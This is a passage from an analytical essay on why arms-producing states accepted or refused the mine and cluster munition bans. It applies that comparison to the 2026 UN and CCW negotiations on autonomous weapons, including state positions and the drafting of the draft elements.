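Risse's doctoral dissertation, *External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control* (2022), examines votes instead. He coded 1,178 arms control resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted after the Cold War by whether they strengthened or weakened arms control, and scored each state's votes accordingly. He used regressions to estimate how one characteristic of a state relates to its votes when the others are held constant. A difference of 0.005 on his scale means that a state votes one step less favourably on one resolution in a hundred, for example by abstaining instead of voting yes.

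Risse counted a country as an arms producer if it had ever hosted one of the world's 100 largest arms companies. In a model covering about 159,000 votes, these producers were no less supportive of arms control than other states. Their estimated support was 0.004 higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Governments with large arms industries evidently do not oppose arms control in general. But Valsella, with around 70 workers at its height, was far too small to make that list, so the result does not rule out that a small firm could put pressure on its government over its own product.

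His findings on threats are more useful. Rivalry with another state made no detectable difference on average. Risse argues that an agreement limits both rivals, so the drawbacks and benefits cancel out. But smaller states that faced a major power voted less favourably on about two resolutions in a hundred. He argues that a major power can shape an agreement to avoid serious limits on itself, leaving its weaker rival at a disadvantage. Finland and Poland fit this closely, since the treaty bound them and not Russia. South Korea's rival is not a major power, but North Korea has also stayed outside both treaties, so joining them would bind South Korea and not its rival.

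In Risse's study, NATO members supported about three fewer resolutions in every hundred than other states, which seems to conflict with the number of NATO members among the producers that accepted bans. Their lower support probably concerns nuclear weapons. In models without a separate measure for NATO, European Union members were clearly less supportive than other states on non-conventional weapons, but no different on conventional ones. By contrast, democracy's association with support was three times as strong for conventional weapons as for non-conventional ones. The larger a state's share of the world's military and industrial resources, the less it supported conventional arms control.

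General Assembly votes are not binding, however, and a government that votes for a resolution may still refuse a treaty. Risse's results show which states are sympathetic to limits on weapons, but they don't show which states would scrap their own.

### Leadership and praise

If producers had accepted the bans only because the sacrifice was small, they would have had little reason to hurry. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, tries to explain why they moved quickly. Scholars call the rapid adoption of a new rule by one state after another a norm cascade, and they usually attribute it to governments copying their peers and campaigners shaming those that lag behind. Petrova argues that both weapons bans spread earlier and differently, with governments that wanted to be seen as leaders moving first and campaigners praising them for it. She also argues that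 opposition from the United States, Russia and China helped, because a new rule can spread in reaction to great powers as well as with their backing.

Britain is good evidence that praise matters, since Brown's office was claiming credit for its position before the treaty existed. But praise did not persuade Brazil to give up cluster munitions in 2008. Brazil had been among the first to sign the mine ban, which it still boasts of, and it could have earned similar credit again. The main difference was that this time it had a rocket trade to lose. Praise seems to have worked best on governments that had little to lose from a ban.

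Belgium fits less well. Garcia found it surprising that Belgium, despite its early national ban, played no leading role in either the CCW or the Oslo process. A government can evidently ban a weapon early without much interest in leading international negotiations.

### Limits of the comparison

Fourteen decisions are too few to separate the effects of conditions that usually occur together. The five states in the table that accepted the cluster munition ban were all European Union members, and four were in NATO. Every state in the table is a democracy, including those that refused, so it cannot show whether democracy matters. A proper test would need to include Russia, China, Iran and other producers outside the treaties, whose governments have explained their refusals much less openly. Leaving them out may make refusal look more reasoned than it is.

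The marks also depend on judgements made with the outcome known. Another reader could call Germany's old stocks dispensable or Finland's replacements adequate. Changing one or two marks would alter the score but not overturn the pattern.

The most serious gap in the evidence concerns industry. Leaked cables show what South Korean officials told the Americans privately, but no comparable record shows what the French, German or Spanish ministries told their arms makers. Firms may have received assurances about future orders, or may have shaped the definition of the weapon before their government presented it. Borrie interviewed many diplomats, but they had little reason to describe such conversations. The finding that industry seldom decided the outcome is therefore better supported for Italy, whose firms left a long public trail, than for the makers of sensor-fuzed shells.

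### Whether bans legitimise the weapons that remain

The importance of a legal substitute supports a sceptical view of these treaties, in which governments ban weapons that powerful armies no longer need and so make the weapons they still want look respectable. Cooper (2011), in *Humanitarian Arms Control and Processes of Securitization*, rejects the common account in which campaigners forced humanitarian concerns on reluctant states. He places the two bans in a much longer history of "pariah" weapons, which governments condemn while treating others as normal.

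Cooper argues that the campaigns succeeded because they matched language Western governments already used. After the Cold War, those governments justified military interventions as humanitarian and presented their new high-tech weapons as legitimate. A campaign against crude, indiscriminate weapons did not threaten either claim. He adds that while mines, cluster munitions and small arms came to be treated as urgent dangers, the trade in major conventional weapons came to seem less of a security problem, which harmed its regulation.

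Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, answers critics including Cooper. She opposes both the realist claim that states only ever ban militarily useless weapons and the radical claim that new law legitimises war and American dominance. She argues that campaigners used "immanent critique", judging an institution by the standards it professes. Armies said they distinguished between soldiers and civilians, so campaigners compared that promise with what the weapons did. This moved decisions about the use of force from commanders and arms control diplomats into public debate. In her view, the resulting treaties restrained American policy and damaged its legitimacy, though she accepts that the campaigns did not fundamentally challenge the laws of war.

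States have accepted bans on useful weapons. Britain gave up the M85 five years after firing more than 100,000 of them in Iraq, and Finland destroyed a million mines that its own working group thought well suited to the country. Advanced technology did not guarantee that a weapon would escape a ban. The treaty banned a Textron weapon that a 2003 Boston Globe headline, cited by Petrova, had called "a more humane bomb", along with Spanish and Swedish weapons that had electronic safeguards.

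Cooper's own argument is subtler and stronger. Germany, France and Sweden could all accept the cluster munition ban while keeping shells that few other countries could make. The treaty also gave those shells a legal standing they had lacked, since a buyer can now point to a definition that excludes them from the ban. But the shells leave far fewer duds, which is a reason to exclude them whoever makes them. That the rule suited its makers therefore does not settle whether it was a good rule.

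Petrova's claim about American restraint has weakened since 2018. The United States has twice cancelled its limits on where it may use mines, sent cluster munitions to Ukraine and begun buying new ones. The claim about legitimacy has held up better. An American admiral condemned Iran's use of cluster munitions by calling the weapons inherently indiscriminate, the same argument campaigners make against American stocks.

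Cooper's charge that the bans drew attention away from the wider arms trade is the hardest to test. Two years after he wrote, governments adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, which Oxfam and other British groups had pursued alongside the cluster munition ban. But the new treaty bound the largest exporter, the United States, less firmly. In April 2019 Donald Trump told the National Rifle Association that the country would withdraw, in effect taking back its signature (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, *Signed but Not Sealed*, 2026).

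## Which arms producers want rules on autonomous weapons

On 29 October 2026, 163 countries in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, voted for the CCW to start negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. Five voted against and nine abstained. The newsletter article *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

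Three weeks later the CCW's review conference failed to open negotiations. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) similarly contrasts the countries that have the technology with a majority that wants a binding agreement.

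That division is roughly right, but several countries don't fit it. Brazil, which refused the cluster munition treaty, probably to protect its rocket trade, is among the leaders of the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Pakistan, which joined neither earlier ban, also wants a treaty. France and Germany could accept negotiations despite their large arms industries, while Latvia and Lithuania, whose industries are small, abstained when the General Assembly voted on the subject in 2024.

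### Four years of votes

Austria and more than 40 other states brought the first resolution on autonomous weapons to the First Committee in 2023. It passed by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the United States and Germany voted for it, according to the news report *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). The number of votes in favour has changed little since then. In 2025 the committee vote was 156 to 5, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. A month later the full Assembly adopted the text by 164 to 6, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). These small differences may reflect how many delegations were present.

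The American vote did change, and there are two plausible reasons. The first is that the texts became more demanding. The 2023 resolution said that governments urgently needed to address the problems these weapons raise, the 2025 one referred to "future negotiation", and the 2026 one called on CCW members to "advance to negotiations". A government could support the 2023 text and reject the 2026 one without changing its mind. The second is that the United States changed presidents in January 2025. Its mine policy has gone back and forth between presidents, so the October 2026 vote may be a poor guide to the American position in 2030.

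Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists every country that withheld support in the General Assembly vote of December 2024. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and 15 others abstained. Comparing those 18 countries with the Monitor's list of cluster munition producers gives a rough test of whether the states that resisted the cluster munition ban are resisting again.

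| Group | States | Voted against or abstained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that make cluster munitions or reserve the right to | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| States that have since left the Mine Ban Treaty (without Poland, counted above) | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| All other UN members | 171 | 5 | 3% |

The gap is very large for such a crude comparison, but it does not establish the cause, since the producers on that list also tend to have large armies, hostile neighbours or both. The list dates from 2026, two years after the vote. The 2024 resolution also arranged consultations in New York, outside the CCW, so some states that abstained may have objected to the venue more than to rules.

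Poland and the three Baltic states abstained in the UN vote on autonomous weapons three months before their defence ministers recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty* (2024) does not list any of them, or Romania or Ukraine, among the states that abstained or voted against a year earlier. Finland, the fifth state to leave the mine treaty, did not abstain. Fear of Russia probably explains both the abstentions and the exits, because none of the Baltic states is a major arms producer.

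### How many states want a treaty

Estimates of support for a binding treaty range from 76 states to 130, depending on how support is defined. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, counts 130 states that have ever expressed general support for a legally binding instrument. By early September, 76 had said they were ready to negotiate on the text then before the CCW. Seventy of those were CCW parties, a majority of the 128. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the November conference, puts the number at 98.

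The campaign wants these numbers to be high, and a general statement of support commits a government to very little. Automated Decision Research has more telling figures on the 26 countries that spoke most often at the expert talks in March 2026. Thirteen supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position. Russia spoke most often, followed by Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil. In the last week of talks, Russia, the United States and South Korea spoke most often. The governments least keen on a treaty therefore put a lot of work into the text.

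Belgium, Brazil, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama went furthest in pushing for rules. According to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), they proposed in October that the CCW negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol that year. Of the seven, only Belgium and Brazil had arms makers that stood to lose from the earlier bans. Belgium's government overrode its manufacturers to ban cluster munitions, but Brazil's did not.

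Among the producers that accepted the earlier bans, Italy, Britain, France, Germany, Spain and South Africa spoke in September about what should come next. None opposed further work on rules, but only South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate. Giving up one weapon seems to make a government less likely to obstruct rules on another, but it doesn't make that government lead the push for them.

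### What the opponents say

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts spent three years drafting a set of elements for an instrument and adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026. The following week, governments said what they wanted to happen next, in speeches recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for any "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions". He argued that existing law applies in full, that autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should decide how people control them. He wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. Russia has held this position since the first resolution. The United Nations record of the 2023 meeting shows that Russia voted against the whole text and separately against several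 paragraphs. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" at the November conference.

Russia is fighting a war with the kind of weapons these rules would cover, and it has a clear interest in keeping them. ZALA, a company linked to the Kalashnikov group, makes the Lancet, a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it). How much of the Lancet's targeting happens without an operator is disputed.

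The United States took a more accommodating tone. Its delegate praised the agreed elements and asked for a mandate lasting several years, with more meetings, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that in November the United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. The proposal resembles the 1% limit on cluster munition duds that the United States set for itself and then postponed.

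Since 1980, American forces have used Raytheon's Phalanx, a ship's gun that can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles without a human decision for each shot, because a crew would be too slow. Newer companies such as Anduril sell drones and the software that lets the drones work in groups. So the United States is being asked to accept rules on weapons it already relies on and expects to need more of. By contrast, the blinding laser it gave up in 1995 had not reached its troops.

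Israel has been selling such weapons the longest. In the 1980s, Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy, which searches for enemy radars and attacks them without further orders. It has sold the Harpy to China, India, South Korea and Turkey. Israel abstained in 2023 and 2024 and voted against in 2026.

On the last day of the expert talks, Turkey's delegate objected to the group's work becoming a step towards a legally binding instrument, according to the United Nations transcript. She said that nothing in the report should limit "legitimate research, development and industrial activities", and that the report must not oblige anyone to share source code or training data. Turkey defended its industry more openly than Brazilian officials ever defended Avibras.

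Turkey has a drone industry to protect. Baykar exports armed drones to dozens of countries, and the state-owned company STM makes the Kargu, a small attack drone. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Kargus had hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before, and that they had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones chose their own targets in Libya. Turkey's refusal to support rules on autonomous weapons could mean that it expects to need them or that it expects to sell them.

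### Ukraine

Ukraine abstained in December 2024, when its army had more reason than almost any other to want drones that can finish an attack without a pilot's control. Jamming breaks the radio link between pilot and drone, often in the last few hundred metres before the target. Companies such as The Fourth Law therefore sell modules that keep the drone on its target after the link fails. Whether such a drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on the definition, since a pilot has usually already picked the target.

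The obvious replacement for a drone that guides itself is one controlled by a pilot, which would stay lawful under any rules now under discussion. But jamming makes piloted drones unusable when the army needs them. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable are immune to jamming, but the cable limits their range. Germany could accept the cluster munition ban because it already had a replacement, the SMArt shell, while Ukraine does not yet have an equivalent replacement for self-guided drones.

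Russia voted against, but Ukraine abstained, perhaps because it depends on European governments, most of which voted in favour. Ukraine was similarly cautious about the mine ban treaty, which it suspended but did not leave.

### China, India and South Korea

None of the three large Asian producers asked for a treaty in September, and none rejected rules outright as Russia did.

China's delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. In 2018 China said it wanted a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. It abstained in 2023 and 2024. Chinese companies have advertised armed drones that can attack with little human help, including Ziyan's Blowfish helicopters. A ban on use alone would restrain such companies even less than the blinding laser protocol did. China's position is therefore closer to refusal than it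 sounds, though China was also slow to support the blinding laser ban.

India voted against the UN General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and abstained on the 2024 one. In September its delegate wanted the expert group to go on deliberating, warned against "stigmatization" of new technologies and said that countries "inhabit different security realities". India fears war with both China and Pakistan. It has bought Israeli loitering munitions, and the Indian company Solar Industries now makes its own, the Nagastra. Campaigners for the earlier bans hoped stigma would restrain the states that didn't join, so India's choice of word suggests that it remembers how those bans were meant to work.

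South Korea's delegate said that the process had to include all the major states, and spoke of future "discussions" without mentioning a treaty. South Korea's SGR-A1, a sentry gun for its northern border, is an early example of an autonomous weapon. It can detect people by itself, but an operator is supposed to give the order to fire. Its developer, Samsung Techwin, has belonged to Hanwha since 2015. South Korea's reasons for keeping the gun are the ones it gave for keeping mines and cluster munitions, yet it is not listed among the states that withheld support in 2023 or 2024. A government risks little by voting for a resolution if it expects the CCW's consensus rule to protect it.

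Singapore, another producer that has stayed out of both bans, argued openly for waiting. Its delegate called a binding treaty the "gold standard", but said that a premature one without the states that have the weapons would hardly be effective. Singapore also wrote a paper on the CCW's options with Belgium, France and Germany.

### Britain, France and Germany

France, Germany and Britain, the three large Western European producers, want the talks to continue and have left the legal form open. France went furthest in September, when its delegate said the next mandate could be for negotiating an instrument, but that France would work with others on one everyone could accept. Germany said it looked forward to work on a "meaningful instrument" but did not say whether it should be binding. Britain praised the consensus and asked for a mandate that would preserve it.

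All three have companies with much to gain. MBDA, a missile maker with British, French, German and Italian operations, makes Brimstone, which can search an area with its own radar and pick out vehicles. Helsing of Munich makes strike drones, has supplied Ukraine, and says a person approves each attack. France and Germany still have the BONUS and SMArt shells, which pick their own targets.

The same governments once hoped to ban only the worst cluster munitions. France now stresses that the agreed elements divide autonomous weapons into those states would ban and those they would regulate. A government with an advanced industry can accept that structure if it expects its own products to be regulated rather than banned.

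Public opinion gives the British, French and German governments some room to support a treaty. Løvold reports that a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, found that 94% of British respondents supported one, with similar support in France and Germany. Campaigners used a similar poll to press the British government in 2008, but to refuse a treaty then, Britain would have had to walk out of the Dublin conference in public, whereas in the CCW a government can let others block one.

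### Scoring the rule

Under the rule drawn from the earlier cases, a producer accepts a ban if its forces can do without the weapon, unless it has a valuable trade to protect. The table applies this rule to 14 states. A "hit" means that the state's position matches the rule's prediction. Britain, France and Germany get no score because their armies are rearming against Russia but none of the three expects an invasion of its own territory, so the rule could predict either position.

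| State | Makers and systems | What the rule expects | Latest known position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Raytheon (Phalanx), Anduril | Refusal: plans for large wars | Voted against, wants a non-binding text | Hit |
| Russia | ZALA (Lancet) | Refusal: at war | Voted against, rejects new rules | Hit |
| Israel | Israel Aerospace Industries (Harpy) | Refusal: frequent wars, exports | Voted against | Hit |
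| Turkey | STM (Kargu), Baykar | Refusal: exports, armed conflicts | Rejects a binding instrument | Hit |
| Ukraine | The Fourth Law and many small firms | Refusal: at war | Abstained in 2024 | Hit, on an old vote |
| India | Solar Industries (Nagastra) | Refusal: two hostile neighbours | Wants more deliberation | Hit |
| China | Ziyan (Blowfish) | Refusal: prepares for war with a major power | Wants a mandate by consensus | Weak hit |
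| South Korea | Hanwha (SGR-A1) | Refusal: northern border | Wants more discussion | Weak hit |
| Pakistan | State-owned NESCOM (Burraq) | Refusal: rivalry with India | Wants a treaty | Miss |
| Austria | Schiebel (Camcopter) | Acceptance: neutral, little need | Wants a treaty | Hit |
| Brazil | XMobots (surveillance drones) | Acceptance: little need, little trade | Wants a treaty | Hit |
| Britain | MBDA (Brimstone) | Unclear | Legal form open | No score |
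| France | KNDS (BONUS), MBDA | Unclear | Legal form open | No score |
| Germany | Helsing (HX-2), Rheinmetall and Diehl (SMArt) | Unclear | Legal form open | No score |

The rule gets ten of the eleven scored states right, or eight if the weak hits for China and South Korea count as misses. Simply guessing that all eleven would resist a treaty would get eight right, or six on the stricter count. The rule does better only on Austria and Brazil, and Austria is an easy case. Schiebel's Camcopter is an unmanned helicopter that navies use mainly for surveillance, so Austria would lose almost nothing under a treaty.

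The scoring has other weaknesses. Each state's expected position was assigned by someone who already knew how it had voted. The proposed rules would also ban some weapons and only regulate others, so they ask less of states than a humanitarian ban would. A government that supports a protocol today may still refuse to sign the final text, and only signing would be comparable with what France or Italy did.

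### Brazil changes sides

Brazil is therefore the best test, because its government stayed out of one treaty and is now pressing for another. In September it delivered a joint statement for 47 countries calling for negotiations on the agreed elements. Brazil's delegate said that merely continuing the talks was "not an acceptable outcome" and called for a legally binding protocol. He regretted that the final text no longer referred to reliable and predictable weapons.

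Trade explains well why Brazil supports rules on autonomous weapons after staying out of the ban on cluster munitions. No Brazilian company has a business in autonomous weapons comparable to the one Avibras had in cluster munitions. Brazil's best-known drone maker, XMobots, sells mostly surveillance aircraft, and Avibras went into court-supervised restructuring in 2022. Brazil's armed forces had no great need of either weapon, so trade is the clearer difference between the two cases.

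Brazil would say it has consistently objected to negotiating outside the CCW, where it wanted a protocol on cluster munitions and now wants one on autonomous weapons. But the cluster munition protocol would probably have allowed Avibras's rockets, and the present proposals on autonomous weapons threaten no Brazilian exporter, so trade interests would also explain Brazil's position. Only a stand-alone treaty on autonomous weapons would show which explanation is right, because Brazil should stay out of that one too if it objects to the forum, but would have no reason to refuse if trade decided the matter in 2008.

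### Why Pakistan wants a treaty

Pakistan called for a ban in 2013, before any other government, and has been one of the most active delegations in the CCW talks. Its support is surprising because it has refused both humanitarian bans and has fought several wars with a larger neighbour. Its main state-owned weapons developer, NESCOM, makes the Burraq, a remotely piloted armed drone.

Pakistan most likely wants rules on autonomous weapons because of India. Joining the Mine Ban Treaty or the cluster munition treaty would have bound Pakistan but not India, which was never going to join either. A CCW protocol could bind both countries, and both accepted the CCW's 1996 mines protocol. Pakistan also has reason to think that India, with its bigger economy and software industry, would win a race in autonomous weapons. In 1907, Britain reasoned in much the same way about bombs dropped from balloons.

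Pakistan's conduct on nuclear weapons supports this reading. Since 2009 it has blocked talks in the Conference on Disarmament on ending the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons, because a halt would leave India with the larger stock. It seems to judge each treaty by its effect on the balance with India, opposing those that would preserve an Indian advantage and supporting a treaty on autonomous weapons because it might prevent a new one.

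A more cynical explanation is that Pakistan supports a treaty because it expects others to block it. Pakistan loses nothing by asking, and India takes some of the blame for refusing. If India agreed to negotiate, Pakistan's response would help show which explanation is right, but India shows no sign of agreeing. Sincere support seems more likely, because Pakistan has put in more than a decade of detailed work, more than it would need to do for show.

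The rule does not fully account for Pakistan. It covers the choice Finland and South Korea faced, which was whether their armies could manage without a weapon that their enemies would keep. A government may accept restrictions it would otherwise refuse if it expects its enemy to give up the weapon too, and it may want them even more if it is the weaker of the two. If so, Pakistan would be unlikely to join a treaty on autonomous weapons that India stayed out of, even though Pakistan has called loudly for one.

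## What an autonomous weapons instrument is likely to leave out

In August 2026 Pakistan's delegate told the expert group that the weapon that worried Pakistan most was a munition sent against a category of objects, over a wide area and for a long time, that picks its own targets. The elements the group adopted on 4 September cover that weapon but do not ban it. They do not cover a drone that completes an attack on a tank its operator picked. They also appear to contain no specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people, though campaigners have long asked for one.

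The elements are not a treaty, as France reminded the group, and negotiators could still change them. But Norway's delegate warned that "once a ceiling has been set, it is hard to change", so an instrument would probably leave out whatever the elements leave out.

### From the December draft to the September report

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, revised its text several times. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists drafts dated 18 December 2025 and 5 June, 7 July and 3 September 2026. The July draft repeated the June text.

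The table's December column comes from GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft (LAWS is the CCW's abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapon systems). The July column draws on the Red Cross's comments and on what delegates said about the draft. The September column comes mainly from in den Bosch's statements to the group on 3 and 4 September, just before it adopted the report.

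| Clause | December 2025 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an autonomous weapon | It can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | The same, unless people determine the specific target or group of targets | Exclusion kept; the test is what the weapon "is capable of" |
| Use that kills nobody | Does not exempt the weapon | Does not exempt the weapon | Does not exempt the weapon |
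| Changes of scope later | Possible exclusion of certain types | Possible exclusion or inclusion | Left open |
| Weapons nobody may use | Those that cannot comply with existing law, or whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit | Kept | Kept |
| Making, storing and transferring such weapons | States "shall refrain" | A version of the clause | Removed on 3 September |
| Permitted targets | "Military objects" in a defined perimeter | Limit removed | No sign of its return |
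| Weapons that target people | No specific ban | No specific ban | No sign of one |

Between December and July, the group added the exclusion for targets that people determine. Norway called the result "a marked step back". Norway had already accepted that a weapon must identify, select and engage a target to count as an autonomous weapon, although it had wanted identification to be an alternative rather than a requirement.

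The clause on making and transferring weapons lasted until the day before adoption. The December version let states keep a few banned weapons for training and for developing countermeasures, an exception much like one in the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

In den Bosch explained why the clause was removed in the United Nations (2026) transcript of 3 September. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. He said the clause might return in negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Armenia had wanted the elements to address transfers and the diversion of weapons to other users. Without the clause, the elements are weaker on this point than the blinding laser protocol, which at least bans transfer.

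### The definition that producers did not get

China, India and Israel wanted the definition to depend on what a weapon is designed to do. China proposed covering only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons", according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the afternoon of 31 August. India and Israel preferred a plain "designed to". The Mine Ban Treaty and the laser protocol are precedents for this approach, since both define the banned weapon by its design.

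In den Bosch argued that armies often use weapons for purposes other than the original one. His example was the German 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved very effective against tanks. Norway added that design intent is hard to prove, because makers design most weapons to produce a physical effect and not specifically to kill people.

On 4 September he stated the outcome for the record. The group's working definition, which it calls the characterization, depends on what a system can do. The group had considered wording based on design purpose or primary function but had not adopted it, according to the United Nations transcript of that day.

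This was a defeat for the producers. The laser protocol lets a maker keep a powerful laser by presenting it as a dazzler, but under the September elements a company could not exempt a drone able to hunt people by selling it as an anti-tank weapon. However, the chair's statement does not bind future negotiators, and the three governments can raise the point again.

### The word "lethal"

The United States, Russia, India, Israel and South Korea wanted the definition itself to refer to lethal force. Russia first suggested adding "causing death to a person", because it thought that attacks on infrastructure alone fell outside the group's mandate. That wording might have exempted weapons that attack radars, ships or power stations, much as the laser protocol's focus on permanent blindness left lasers against sensors and cameras legal.

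Panama asked whether the word "lethal" in the definition would exclude a weapon that caused a civilian to lose a limb. Belgium worried about cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons. Norway pointed out that a definition based on deaths would be impractical because nobody could apply it until after the weapon had fired. Campaigners had objected to the word long before. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), from a British group that works on weapons law, argued that lethality is an effect of a weapon and not one of its characteristics.

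In den Bosch inserted "with lethal force" on 31 August and said he needed it for consensus. He relied on the companion clause, under which a weapon still counts even if a particular use only injures people or damages objects. Switzerland suggested "with force" instead, and the United States was open to that. He said in his 4 September statement that capability also governs "the manner of engagement", which suggests that some wording on force survived, though he did not say which.

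Either version would do little for producers. Almost any armed drone is capable of killing someone, whatever its owner aims it at.

### Targets that a person has chosen

The exclusion for chosen targets matters much more. The elements do not cover an autonomous weapon when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine its specific target or "specific group of targets". Similarly, the Mine Ban Treaty allows a Claymore only when a soldier fires it.

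Turkey, Israel, China and the United States supported the exclusion, which Turkey's delegate called "dear to our heart". The dispute was over how large a group of targets could be and still be excluded. Pakistan argued that armies define groups by shared characteristics. If such a group counted as specific, the exclusion would remove most of the weapons that the definition was meant to cover. Switzerland gave the example of all the tanks in a populated area over a long period. The Red Cross, Brazil and Austria proposed "group of specific targets" instead. China, by contrast, asked to delete the sentence that keeps weapons with a preset list of target types inside the definition, because it feared that the sentence would cover ordinary missiles.

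In den Bosch kept both sentences and his own wording, but he recorded an interpretation that largely answers Pakistan's point. Under that interpretation, the attackers must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation, and a category within which the weapon selects the targets does not count.

In the United Nations (2026) transcript of 1 September, Norway gave examples of what the exclusion would cover. Norway said it would apply to one enemy vehicle with a known number plate or a convoy of tanks on a particular road, but not to three enemy soldiers in different parts of a battlefield, even if the operator had picked out each of them.

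Brazil raised a separate problem about time. An ordinary fire-and-forget missile reaches its target quickly, so the operator still has a fair idea of the situation when it hits. A loitering munition might search for its assigned target for hours or days, while civilians move into the area. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also determined the time and circumstances of the attack.

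In den Bosch tried adding "and the moment of engagement". Britain replied that mines, loitering munitions and guided missiles all lack a precise moment of engagement fixed in advance. Turkey objected that a weapon would now have to meet two conditions to escape the definition. China noted that armies had used passively triggered weapons since the First World War, and said the wording would class many of them as autonomous. Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement" and the United States "the timing of the attack". In his statement on 4 September, in den Bosch explained the choice of targets but did not mention timing, so it is unclear whether Brazil got any of these changes.

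The instrument would probably also leave out software that recommends targets to people. France said a system falls outside the definition if a person does the targeting, and Australia said the aim was not to cover systems that only supply information. An officer who approves a computer's suggestions within seconds might still count as having determined the target.

### Missile defences and other existing weapons

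The elements leave negotiators free to exclude whole types of weapon later. Czechia wants to exempt defences that must react within seconds, such as air defence systems and devices that protect vehicles from incoming fire. China wants to exclude long-standing technologies that other rules already cover. Italy preferred to postpone any list of exclusions until the negotiations.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions is a precedent, since Britain won a late exemption from it for air defence munitions. The treaty also exempts weapons that pass the five tests of Article 2(2)(c), as the French and German shells did. Norway did not object strongly to leaving ships' defensive guns and some fire-and-forget missiles out of an autonomous weapons instrument, but thought including them would also do no harm, because they raised few concerns about human control.

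Producers need such exemptions less than they did in 2008. The Oslo process reversed the burden of proof, banning any weapon that met the definition of a cluster munition unless its owner could justify an exception. Pakistan and France both stressed that the current definition of autonomous weapons neither bans nor permits anything. Weapons that meet it would be regulated, but only some would be banned.

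### What the Red Cross wants to add

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions to the July draft. One would ban autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ban would cover weapons designed for such attacks and weapons that armies use that way.

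The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons used against people would not seriously risk breaking the law. The weapons would have to recognise civilians, as well as soldiers who are wounded, sick or trying to surrender. The Red Cross also expects them to spread to armed groups, criminals and the police. The CCW covers only armed conflict, so its rules would not directly govern policing. Sri Lanka, the Holy See and Stop Killer Robots also asked for a ban.

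The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of their use, location or purpose. The Red Cross gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon with the bus on its target list might strike it after it had returned to civilian use.

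This limit was in the March 2025 draft, and Stop Killer Robots welcomed it as a step towards dealing with weapons that target people. The December wording, "military objects", was looser because a house can become a military object when soldiers occupy it. By July, that wording had been removed too.

Most of the recorded arguments against these additions are indirect. The United States and Turkey argued that human control is not a legal standard in itself, and that the elements should help armies apply existing law. That objection applies more strongly to the Red Cross proposals, which the Red Cross itself says go beyond existing law in places. Ukraine's delegate cautioned against asking for too much, saying that an instrument's effectiveness would depend on how ready states were to accept it.

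There is also a military argument against these limits. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets, and an army defending a border may need to stop infantry when jamming has cut the link between its weapons and their operators. South Korea's sentry gun was built for use against attackers on foot. A ban on targeting people would rule out the autonomous version of such a weapon, and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would stop an autonomous weapon from attacking a bridge that an enemy army was crossing.

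The Red Cross has the stronger argument about surrender, because a soldier who has surrendered may look much like one who is still fighting, while a tank is recognizable whoever is inside it. The military argument is stronger for objects, since a commander can often confirm that a bridge is in military use. A state that expects an invasion may still give more weight to its need for the weapon than to the risk of unlawful killings, as Finland did with mines.

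The Red Cross called the July elements a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a binding treaty, and it does not treat its additions as a condition for talks.

### Bans that repeat existing law

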